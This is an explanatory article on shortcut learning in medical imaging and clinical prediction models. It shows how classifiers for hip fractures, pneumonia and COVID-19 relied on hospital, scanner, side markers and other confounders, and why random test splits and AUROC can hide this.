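# Shortcut learning in medical imaging and clinical prediction models

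## What is a shortcut in a clinical model, and why can ordinary testing miss it?

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model gets answers right by relying on a feature that merely accompanies the right answer in the data used to develop it. The model then makes mistakes where that feature is missing. In medicine, the feature may be the hospital that took an X-ray, the brand of the scanner, a ruler laid beside a mole, or a tube that a doctor has already put into the patient's chest.

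A clinical prediction model takes information about a patient and returns the probability that the patient has a disease now or will have some later outcome, such as death in hospital. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* that there are more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease alone, and that clinics routinely use very few published models.

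### Training, testing and the usual scores

Many clinical models are classifiers, which sort cases into classes such as "fracture" and "no fracture". Developers build them from cases that already have a label, meaning the recorded answer. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) used 23,557 hip X-rays from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, and took the labels from radiologists' written reports with the help of a text-reading program. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the labels. The model receives pixels and a yes-or-no label for each X-ray, but no definition of a fracture.

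Developers hold back some labelled cases and score the finished model on them. Badgeley and colleagues held out about a quarter of their X-rays and made sure no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

A classifier usually gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the model flags a patient as ill. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged. Suppose two ill patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy patients score 0.6 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags one ill patient and one healthy patient, so sensitivity and specificity are both 50%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises sensitivity to 100% and leaves specificity at 50%. Raising it to 0.7 instead leaves sensitivity at 50% and raises specificity to 100%.

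The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. The four patients above form four ill–healthy pairs, and the ill patient scores higher in three of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Many papers call the same quantity AUC or the "c statistic". AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any feature that puts ill patients above healthy ones will raise it, whether or not that feature has anything to do with the illness.

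### What makes a shortcut possible

The standard account, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions, such as those of the real world. In its toy example, a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position instead of shape.

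In a clinical model, a shortcut is a feature that the model relies on and that predicts the label in the available data, but would not do so reliably where the model will be used. A model can take a shortcut only if the feature is associated with the label and the model can detect the feature in its input.

In the hip-fracture data, many variables met both conditions. Badgeley and colleagues listed 19 variables for each X-ray besides fracture. Five described the patient, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 described how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner used and the order's priority. Fifteen of the 19 were associated with fracture, and all 19 could be predicted from the image better than chance. The AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for the order's priority, compared with 0.78 for fracture.

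Meeting the conditions makes a shortcut available, but the model may not use it. To test whether it did, Badgeley and colleagues built matched test sets, in which the healthy cases resemble the ill ones on the suspect variables, so that these variables no longer distinguish the two groups. Matching on age and sex barely changed the AUROC (0.76). Matching on all the patient variables lowered it to 0.67, and matching on the hospital variables as well lowered it to 0.52 (confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58), which is indistinguishable from guessing.

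They then ran the same kind of test on another hip-fracture model, which Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. It scored 0.99 both before and after matching. The comparison is imperfect because the Australian records had fewer variables to match on, but it is still good evidence that a model can detect hip fractures without relying on such shortcuts. The Adelaide model had twice as many training images, a higher share of fractures, and a first step that zoomed in on the joint at high resolution. The New York model had only 572 X-rays with fractures to learn from, and all its images were shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels, a size at which a fine crack may well disappear.

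Models can learn shortcuts because training rewards low error, however the model achieves it. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) explain that models tend to favour rules that are easier to learn and less noisy. A model may therefore rely on a clear sign of something else instead of an unreliable sign of disease.

### Why a random split hides the problem

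Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays taken on two scanners, 500 from ill patients and 500 from healthy ones. Scanner A, in the emergency department, took the X-rays of 400 of the ill patients and 100 of the healthy ones. Scanner B took the rest. Imagine a useless model that recognises only the scanner and calls every X-ray from scanner A "ill".

The developers shuffle the X-rays and set 200 aside for testing. Because the split is random, about 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones in the test set come from scanner A, as in the training set. The useless model therefore has a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% and an AUROC of about 0.80. In a hospital that sends patients to its scanners without regard to how ill they look, the model's AUROC would be 0.5.

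The held-out cases are new to the model, but they come from the same process that created the association. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with the stars and moons. Shape, position and even a count of white pixels (moons are smaller) all solve the original task, so no test on pictures of the same sort can distinguish these rules. Collins and colleagues object on similar grounds to calling two halves of a shuffled dataset "independent", since both come from the same source. More elaborate ways of reusing the data, such as cross-validation, in which each portion serves as the test set in turn, do not help if every portion has the same link between scanner and disease.

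*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* shows the effect in a controlled experiment. It tests classifiers for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, on images made with light and sound. The researchers controlled how strongly the imaging device was linked to disease in both the training and test data. A classifier trained on data with a moderate link did well only when the link was as strong or stronger in the test data, and its AUROC fell sharply otherwise. A classifier trained on data without the link performed consistently on every test set.

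An internal test uses held-out cases from the same source as the training data. An external test uses cases from a hospital or other source that supplied no training data. Researchers have long relied on internal tests. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) cites a systematic review of 516 studies of AI for diagnostic imaging, of which 6% included an external test. An external test can expose a shortcut if the link between feature and label differs at the new site. If the other hospital also X-rays its sickest patients on the same type of machine, the model's score may stay high there too.

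### Where shortcuts come from

Some shortcuts come from how and where staff acquired the data, including the hospital, the scanner, the settings and the lettering on the film. For example, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes in its review of earlier cases that classifiers of brain scans can use the MRI machine's manufacturer as a shortcut.

Other shortcuts are signs of treatment already given. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the example of a chest drain, a tube that lets air out of the chest after a lung has collapsed. The drain is visible on the X-ray and is associated with the diagnosis because doctors insert it after diagnosing the collapse.

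Patient traits such as age, sex, race and body size can also serve as shortcuts. For example, an enlarged heart is more common in older people, so a model that estimates age from a chest X-ray can use it to help predict the diagnosis (*RoentMod*, 2025). *RoentMod* also proposes a source that fits none of these groups. Developers often train one model on many findings at once, and the model may then use one finding as a stand-in for another that tends to occur with it.

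These categories overlap. A portable X-ray machine is equipment, but staff bring it to patients who are too ill to move, so its mark on the film also reflects the care they received. Steinmann and colleagues instead classify shortcuts by whether the association exists in the world or only in the sample, which affects the remedy. If one clinic supplied all the ill cases and another all the healthy ones, better sampling will weaken the resulting link. But doctors everywhere treat collapsed lungs with drains, so a larger and more representative collection of X-rays will still link the two.

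### What a shortcut is not

Overfitting also makes a model look better than it is, but it does so because the model has fitted chance patterns in its training cases. Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that predicts death after injury, to which they added ten predictors of pure noise. Its AUROC in the full data of 20,207 patients was 0.815. When they built the model from small samples and scored it on those same samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. Testing on held-out cases reveals this optimism, and more data reduces it. Neither is reliable against a shortcut, because the held-out cases share the association and, as Geirhos and colleagues stress, very large datasets also contain shortcut opportunities.

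A fall in performance at a new hospital does not prove a shortcut either. Patients there may be at an earlier stage of the disease, when the signs are fainter, or the healthy group may include more people with conditions that look similar. Even a model that relies only on signs of the disease would then do worse. Kelly and colleagues cite a detector of abnormal chest X-rays whose specificity, at one fixed threshold, ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five datasets. Variation that wide means the threshold should be checked before it is used at a new hospital, but it does not identify the cause.

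The hardest predictors to judge are those that are not part of the disease but are still legitimate to use, such as age, which doctors use routinely. *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. Age is a recognised risk factor and its link to the disease will still hold when the model is in use, so forcing the model to disregard age would make it worse. The paper contrasts this with a model that predicts biopsy results from pictures of skin lesions. If some racial groups have poorer access to dermatology clinics, the patients in the dataset will show a distorted link between race and disease. In both cases the disease is more common in one group than another, and a developer cannot tell from the numbers alone which link is sound.

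Jones and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for deciding whether a link is a shortcut, which is to ask whether it would persist in an unbiased clinic. The rule is useful, but applying it requires knowledge of the clinic, and two people with that knowledge may disagree about what an unbiased clinic looks like.

### Why the definition is in dispute

Researchers do not agree on what makes an association improper. In statistics a "spurious" correlation is one that is not causal, and *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, keeps that element: its definition speaks of non-causal correlations that are unstable when the data change. Few others hold to it. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12 of them. The commonest complaint against a correlation, in 126 papers,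 was that it does not generalise to new data. In 104 it was irrelevance to the task, in 80 harm, and in 53 the fact that no human would use it. (A paper could make several of these complaints.)

For a scanner mark in a diagnostic model, all of these objections apply, so the choice of definition hardly matters. For age and sex, some of the objections can apply without the others. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) propose a narrower definition for such traits in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, because a trait like age may have both a real biological link to the disease and a misleading one in the same dataset. Under their definition, a model's use of the trait is a shortcut if it does not considerably improve performance but does affect fairness, which they measure as equal performance across groups of patients. The drawback is that somebody has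 to decide how much improvement is considerable.

The definition by generalisation is also incomplete, as Bell and Wang point out. No correlation holds under every conceivable change of data, so "does not generalise" means little unless authors specify where the model is supposed to work, which they rarely do. For clinical models, the intended use can settle this, because each model has one, or should. Relying on a chest drain is a serious fault in a tool meant to spot collapsed lungs that nobody has noticed yet, since those patients have no drain. The drain may be quite a good clue in a program that sorts an archive of old X-rays for researchers.

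Badgeley and colleagues argue that if a program makes the diagnosis alone, it may as well use the patient's age and the urgency of the order, whether or not anyone knows it does. But a radiologist who receives the program's score already knows the patient's age and that he fell yesterday. If the score reflects the same facts without her knowing, she will count them twice.

Researchers simulated a radiologist using the image score by combining it with the patient's details as though the two were separate pieces of evidence. The AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a single model that used both together and could allow for the overlap between them. The loss is small, and the simulated radiologist was a formula, so the figures can't show how much real doctors would be misled. They do show that a feature can help a model that works alone but make its advice to someone else less useful.

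## Can a model tell which hospital or machine took an X-ray, and does it use this?

A model could identify the scanner almost perfectly from the New York hip X-rays, and the fracture model did no better than chance on a test set where such clues no longer helped. A year earlier, some of the same researchers had found a related problem in chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 films from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York, and 3,807 from a network in Indiana.

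Pneumonia labels were far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of films) than at NIH (1.2%) or in Indiana (1.0%). The researchers offer two reasons. Most Mount Sinai films were bedside X-rays of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana films came from outpatients. Also, the program that labeled Mount Sinai's films from radiologists' reports counted a film as positive even when the report mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

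### How far the hospital alone can take a model

Zech and colleagues trained the same type of neural network three times: on NIH films, on Mount Sinai films, and on both together. They tested each version on films from held-out patients at those two hospitals and on all the Indiana films, which none of the three had seen in training. The AUROCs were:

| Training films | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
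|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-hospital model did worse at the other large hospital than at its own. The model trained on both did far better on new patients from those two hospitals, with an AUC of 0.931, but its AUC was only 0.815 in Indiana. At a threshold that catches about 95% of pneumonia cases, its specificity was 71% on the pooled test set and 23% in Indiana, so a clinic there would have received false alarms for roughly three in four patients without pneumonia.

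In the bottom row, the model scored 0.931 on the mixture of two hospitals but 0.733 and 0.805 on the hospitals separately. This is possible because the mixed test set contains pairs in which the ill patient and the other patient come from different hospitals. For those pairs, knowing the hospital is often enough to tell which patient is ill.

The paper's table of counts shows how much a model could gain from identifying the hospital. For example, a rule could score every Mount Sinai film 1 and every NIH film 0, regardless of what the lungs look like.

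Mount Sinai had 42,396 films, of which 14,515 were with pneumonia and 27,881 without. NIH had 112,120 films, of which 1,353 were with pneumonia and 110,767 without. Together they had 15,868 films with pneumonia and 138,648 without.

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 / 15,868 = 91.5% of the pneumonia films. NIH supplied 110,767 / 138,648 = 79.9% of the films without pneumonia.

Now draw one film of each kind at random, counting a tie as half. There are four possible combinations.

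| Pneumonia film from | Other film from | Chance of this pair | Credit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 0.915 × 0.799 = 0.731 | 1 | 0.731 |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 0.915 × 0.201 = 0.184 | ½ | 0.092 |
| NIH | NIH | 0.085 × 0.799 = 0.068 | ½ | 0.034 |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 0.085 × 0.201 = 0.017 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to an AUROC of 0.857. Zech and colleagues ran this check after outside reviewers had read their analysis, and got 0.861 on their test films, which had a slightly different mix of patients. A rule that ignores the lungs therefore has a higher AUROC than either single-hospital model achieved on its own patients.

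This doesn't prove that the pooled model used the hospital to make its predictions. The model trained only at Mount Sinai also did better on the two hospitals' films combined (0.862) than on either hospital's films alone, and it could not have learned that NIH patients rarely have pneumonia because it was not trained on any NIH films. Perhaps Mount Sinai's patients were sicker and their films looked worse.

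### Changing only the pneumonia rates

To find out, the researchers built five artificial cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, with equal rates in men and women. The cohorts were designed to differ only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The researchers trained a separate model on each cohort and tested it on new patients from both hospitals and on the Indiana films.

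| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, both training hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the model did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it did at the training hospitals, whichever one had more pneumonia. Because this held even when NIH had most of the pneumonia, the pooled model's high score was probably not due only to Mount Sinai having sicker patients. By the arithmetic above, a rule that uses only the hospital would score about 0.71 when the rates are 9% and 1%, and about 0.76 when they are 9.9% and 0.1%.

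The Indiana column is less certain because only 39 Indiana films had pneumonia. The confidence interval for its lowest score (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps the one for the balanced model (0.645 to 0.819). The gap between the two columns is firmer. It was statistically significant for all four unequal cohorts and absent for the balanced one. This is still the clearest demonstration in chest radiology that a difference in disease rates between hospitals is enough to make a model rely on which hospital took the film.

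### What in the picture gives the hospital away

Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai films and 95.6% of Indiana films.

Some of the clues are easy to see. When a technician takes an X-ray, they place a small metal token in the corner of the field to mark the patient's left or right side, and these tokens differ between hospitals. The network responded strongly to them. It didn't need them, though. The researchers divided 100 NIH films into 49 regions each, and on average 36 of the regions were individually enough for the network to name NIH with at least 95% certainty. (A region deep in such a network also picks up information from its surroundings, so this figure probably overstates how much each patch contains.)

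In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on only small squares cut from the middle of X-rays. The X-rays came from four public datasets: MIMIC-CXR from Boston, CheXpert from Stanford, the NIH collection, and PadChest from Spain. The networks identified the correct dataset 99.4% of the time from squares 128 pixels wide, 90.4% at 32 pixels, and 73.0% at 8 pixels. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. A square of 8 by 8 pixels is too small to show a side marker or much anatomy, which leaves brightness and fine texture. These depend on the detector and the software that processed its signal.

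Portable machines leave a different kind of trace because the beam usually passes through the patient in the opposite direction. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the beam passes from back to front. For a patient in bed, staff slide the detector behind the back, and the beam passes from front to back. The heart is then farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. The projection is also a sign that someone judged the patient too ill to stand.

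Radiologists also need to know the projection. *Mask of Truth* (2025), which tests models on images with parts blanked out and finds strong signs of shortcut learning in chest X-rays, quotes a radiologist who said of one film that the diagnosis would depend heavily on the projection. A model that recognises a front-to-back film and allows for the heart looking larger is reading it as a good radiologist would. But if the model raises the probability of pneumonia because such films are often taken of bedridden patients, who often have pneumonia, it is relying on the patient's circumstances rather than on signs of disease in the lungs.

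Such traces also exist within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test films correctly. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Looking at the films by hand, the researchers found that the wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The archive had stored the Fujifilm images with inverted colours, so that air was white, and with distinctive lettering. Training a model only on one hospital's patients therefore does not avoid the problem. *RoentMod* describes the same problem in intensive care and outpatient clinics, which can differ in how their films look and how ill their patients are.

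Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, also note that each dataset's curators shrink the images and adjust the contrast in their own way before release. They trained a network to sort films by source, using the same four datasets as Compton and colleagues. It correctly identified 100% of the Boston and NIH films, 99.9% of the Spanish ones and 89.7% of the Stanford ones. Every film had the back-to-front projection, so the network could not have relied on differences in projection.

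Cropping the corners of X-rays and evening out their brightness would probably not hide which dataset they came from. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) went further, blacking out everything except the heart, the lungs and the large vessels between them, and rescaling the pixel values of each image to a common standard. A network still identified the source dataset 98.96% of the time.

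Models trained on X-rays can produce absurd results. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research collection, to train models to predict whether a person avoided beer or refried beans. *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Dartmouth Health's own account of the study, describes the models as surprisingly accurate. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a 2026 paper on the language people use about AI, calls the accuracy for beans moderate, which is probably a safer description.

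Neither habit visibly changes the knee. The researchers traced the predictions to clues such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Eating habits vary from place to place, so a model that recognises the site can guess fairly well whether a patient eats beans. The models could also learn to predict the year of the X-ray. When the researchers tried to remove such clues, results improved only slightly, because the models turned to clues they had previously ignored. This matters most for studies that report a new link between an image and some trait. If a model finds signs of a disease that no radiologist can see, the first thing to check is whether the same model can also predict who eats beans.

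### The trace in today's models

A model trained only to detect disease can still retain information about which hospital an X-ray came from. Compton and colleagues tested for this with probes, which are small models trained to predict an attribute from another model's internal features. The features of every disease model they had trained distinguished the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals that had supplied none of that model's training data. The same features gave only 70 to 80% accuracy on the disease itself.

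Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, examined 18 public foundation models, trained variously on chest X-rays, tissue slides, retinal photographs and everyday pictures. They ran each model on 20,000 chest X-rays from 79 American sites and trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the resulting features. The probes identified the scanner's manufacturer correctly for 85.7% of X-rays, choosing among 15 manufacturers; always guessing the most common one would be right for 31.9%. They identified the institution correctly for 46.6%, choosing among 37, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common.

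The second result is well below the near-perfect scores on the public datasets, partly because the task has more possible answers and the classifier is simpler. Part of the 99% figures also probably comes from how each public dataset's curators processed their files. If so, those figures overstate how easily a model can tell one hospital from its neighbours.

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also measured how much the models agreed on which X-rays were most similar to a given one. The source dataset alone accounted for 48% of the variation in that agreement, the projection for 36%, and the 14 medical findings for 10%.

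### Two hip-fracture models, two answers

A model's features may reveal which hospital took an X-ray even if its diagnosis doesn't depend on the hospital. The two hip-fracture models described earlier differ in whether their diagnoses depend on the hospital, largely because of how their developers built them.

Badgeley and colleagues' model scored 0.78 for fracture and 0.52 after full matching. They took a network trained to classify everyday photographs and used it unchanged to turn each X-ray into 2,048 numbers. They compressed these into ten and fitted a simple formula to predict fracture from the ten. The scanner model was the best explanation for eight of them, so the formula worked from a summary that mostly described the machine and was unlikely to preserve signs of a fine crack. The researchers chose this quick method to compare many models, and they say they were not trying to build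 the best one.

Hospital variables, such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority, predicted fractures better than the X-ray image did. They gave an AUROC of 0.89 on their own, and adding the image did not improve it. Matching patients on symptoms made the odds of fracture similar on the two main scanners, which is consistent with staff sending patients with different complaints to different machines.

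*Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) used ten years of pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, taken on a wide variety of equipment. One small network picked out the frontal views. A second found the neck of the femur, where these fractures occur, and cropped a 1,024-pixel square around it at full resolution from films more than 3,000 pixels wide. This also removed much of the film's edge, where markers and lettering tend to be. A third network excluded hips with metal implants, a sign of earlier surgery.

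They then trained the fracture network from scratch on 45,492 images to predict the type of fracture as well as its presence. A scanner mark is little help in predicting the type. They also labelled the images more carefully, combining surgical records with radiology reports to get labels that were about 95% accurate. Then, in several rounds, a radiologist reviewed the cases where a partly trained model disagreed with the label, which raised label accuracy on the test set above 99.9%.

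The finished model had an AUROC of 0.994 on 3,354 images from the emergency department, 348 of which showed fractures. At one threshold it found 95% of the fractures. The radiologists who wrote the original reports found an estimated 97%, but they often had extra views. The model's score stayed about the same when Badgeley and colleagues matched the patients.

Two of the Adelaide developers co-authored that re-test, but there is a second reason to trust the result. A shortcut can raise the AUROC only as far as the shortcut itself separates ill from healthy patients. In New York, all the hospital variables together reached 0.89, so shortcuts of that kind cannot produce 0.99 on their own.

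It is less clear which difference in construction mattered most. Shrinking the images probably wasn't the main factor, because the AUROC dropped by only 0.035 when Gale and colleagues tried pretrained networks that needed smaller images. The remaining candidates are the crop, the cleaner labels and the larger number of fractures, and neither paper separates their effects.

### Why a second hospital's data can make a model worse

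When a model does badly at another hospital, the natural response is to add that hospital's data to the training set. Compton and colleagues tested this on their four public datasets, using nine labels such as pneumonia and enlarged heart. For each label, they trained one model on data from one hospital and another on data from that hospital plus a second, then tested both models on patients from the two hospitals.

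They scored the models by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test patients (ill and not ill, at each hospital). Adding the second hospital's data to the training set lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from that hospital. When they kept the training set the same size by replacing some of the first hospital's X-rays with the second's, the figure rose to 51%.

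Their explanation starts from the same difference in disease rates that Zech and colleagues manipulated. Suppose a disease is common at hospital A and rare at hospital B. Knowing a patient's hospital doesn't help predict illness within either hospital, but it does once a developer pools the data. A model that uses this shortcut will do better on A's ill patients and B's healthy ones, and worse on A's healthy patients and B's ill ones. A model that had only learned the signs of disease better should not get worse on any group. In 37 of the 47 cases where pooling did harm, accuracy rose for the patients the shortcut helps classify correctly and fell for the rest.

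The losses tended to be larger when the added hospital had less of the disease, so part of the effect may have a simpler explanation. A model trained on a smaller share of ill patients may label fewer X-rays as diseased at every hospital. This can lower accuracy, which, unlike AUROC, depends on the decision threshold.

Pooling nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but often did harm with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to see, so a model has more to gain from using the hospital as a clue. Worst-group accuracy was low for both sets of models, with a median of 0.36 for enlarged heart and 0.16 for pneumonia.

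One remedy is to balance the data by discarding healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the two disease rates match. Of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, balancing beat unbalanced pooling in 45, but it also beat training on one hospital in only 33 of those 45. Of the 61 cases where pooling had helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because it discards data.

Pooling data from several hospitals may still help. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the pooled model scored higher in Indiana (0.815) than either single-hospital model (0.725 and 0.756), although the confidence intervals overlap. But its developers would have expected it to score 0.931 there.

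Newer network designs have not removed the gap. Rafferty and colleagues trained seven designs on each of the four public datasets and tested them on the other three, averaging the AUROC over six labels. Models trained on the Boston films scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on new Boston patients and between 0.50 and 0.58 on Stanford's. Models trained on the Spanish films scored between 0.92 and 0.94 on Spanish films, between 0.81 and 0.83 on NIH films, and between 0.53 and 0.65 on Stanford films. There were exceptions, such as one network trained at Stanford that scored 0.82 there and 0.88 in Spain.

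We can't attribute all of this to hospital traces, because the experiment did not test whether the disease models used them. Faulty labels are another likely cause. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 images from the Boston dataset and 120 from Stanford's, and each agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in each dataset. One agreed with 35% of Stanford's pneumonia labels and the other with 15%. A model that has learned one hospital's labelling errors will also lose accuracy at another hospital, whatever machine took the X-ray.

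## Why did COVID-19 detectors fail at new hospitals?

Zech and colleagues built artificial cohorts with pneumonia rates of 9.9% at one hospital and 0.1% at the other, and that gap was enough to make a model rely on the hospital to predict pneumonia. Many COVID-19 detectors from 2020 learned from data with an even larger gap, where all the X-rays from one source were of patients with COVID-19 and none from the other source were.

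### How researchers assembled the training sets

Researchers wanted to build detectors quickly, but they had few X-rays of patients with the new disease. The main public source was a GitHub repository that Joseph Cohen and colleagues compiled from figures in scientific papers and from websites. It held 408 X-rays from 262 patients when DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used it in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). For patients without COVID-19, developers used large existing archives such as the NIH collection of 112,120 X-rays, all from one American hospital.

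When all the COVID-19-positive images come from one source and all the negative images from another, any consistent difference between the sources, such as lettering, cropping or brightness, predicts the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave and colleagues describe this as close to the worst possible confounding. Training methods that force a model to disregard the source can't help, because in these data knowing the source is the same as knowing the diagnosis.

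Some studies made the problem worse by their choice of healthy patients. *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images* (Maguolo and Nanni, 2020) describes an early study that reported 98% accuracy on 50 COVID-19 X-rays from the GitHub repository and 50 healthy ones from Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets. The Kaggle X-rays were of children, so a model could have scored well by recognising small bodies.

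Using more data sources did not necessarily break the link between source and diagnosis. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) drew on eight sources, but 418 of its 503 COVID-19 X-rays came from the GitHub repository, and 1,000 of its 1,016 normal X-rays came from a single Kaggle competition that supplied no COVID-19 cases.

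### Half the performance disappeared

DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt a typical detector to see what it had learned. They combined the GitHub and NIH X-rays and trained a type of neural network that several published detectors had used. They kept all of each patient's X-rays in either the training set or the test set.

The network did very well on held-out X-rays from the same two sources. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, it lost half of its predictive performance. (A perfect model that lost half of its advantage over guessing would have an AUROC of 0.75.)

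The researchers had expected a model trained on the Spanish data to be safer because the positive and negative X-rays came from the same regional hospital system and were published by the same team. The negatives were 96,270 X-rays from PadChest, and the positives were 1,596 X-rays from 1,015 patients. But a network trained on these data also did well on held-out Spanish X-rays and poorly on the GitHub and NIH ones. The two collections still differed, since the positives came from several hospitals and the negatives from one in Valencia. They also covered different periods, so equipment and image processing may have changed between them.

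DeGrave and colleagues checked several other possible causes of this drop. Simpler models, which some researchers had thought less prone to shortcuts, showed the same gap, as did a model that predicted only COVID-19 instead of 15 findings at once.

They also considered whether the labels meant different things in the two datasets. X-rays published in journal articles probably show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from virus and antibody tests, and an infected person can have a normal-looking X-ray. The researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the performance gap remained. This makes shortcuts the most likely explanation, although the direct evidence comes from examining the network itself.

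### Tracing the cause

The researchers began with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. To make each map, they blended an X-ray with a COVID-negative one, measured how steeply the output changed with each pixel, and multiplied that by the difference between the two X-rays at that pixel. They then averaged the results over many blends and many COVID-negative X-rays to give each pixel a score.

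The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the metal side markers, arrows and other annotations found only in the GitHub images, the image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

A saliency map shows where a model is sensitive but not what it responds to there. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained networks to edit COVID-negative X-rays until a second network could not distinguish them from COVID-positive ones, and vice versa. An X-ray edited in one direction and then back had to match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

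The editing networks made the lungs cloudier to add COVID-19 and clearer to remove it, which matches what radiologists look for. But they also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and they changed the brightness of the image borders. The detectors reliably gave the edited images the opposite diagnosis. Since the edits altered lungs and markers together, we can't tell which changes affected the diagnosis.

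To separate them, the researchers took one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative X-ray and swapped only the side markers by hand. They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of COVID-19 to the probability of no COVID-19.

- The marker from the positive X-ray raised the negative X-ray's log odds by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. A model that had estimated the chance of COVID-19 at 0.1% would now estimate it at 99.9%.
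- The marker from the negative X-ray lowered the positive X-ray's log odds by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280.

Pasting in any patch might change a network's output, so for comparison they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of these lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative X-ray's score more.

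Shoulder position had a similar effect. The shoulders tended to touch the upper edge of COVID-positive images and to sit slightly lower in negative ones. When the researchers moved a COVID-negative patient's shoulders and collarbones to the top corners of the image, the log odds rose by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. Because these figures come from individual images, they show that a marker or shoulder position can reverse the diagnosis, but not how often this happens across all patients.

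Some shortcuts still work at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex and the X-ray's projection, and both predictions worked well on the other dataset. If men are more likely than women to test positive in both places, for example, a detector that uses sex will keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital without being any better at recognizing disease in the lungs. Part of the performance that the detectors kept on the Spanish data may therefore also come from shortcuts.

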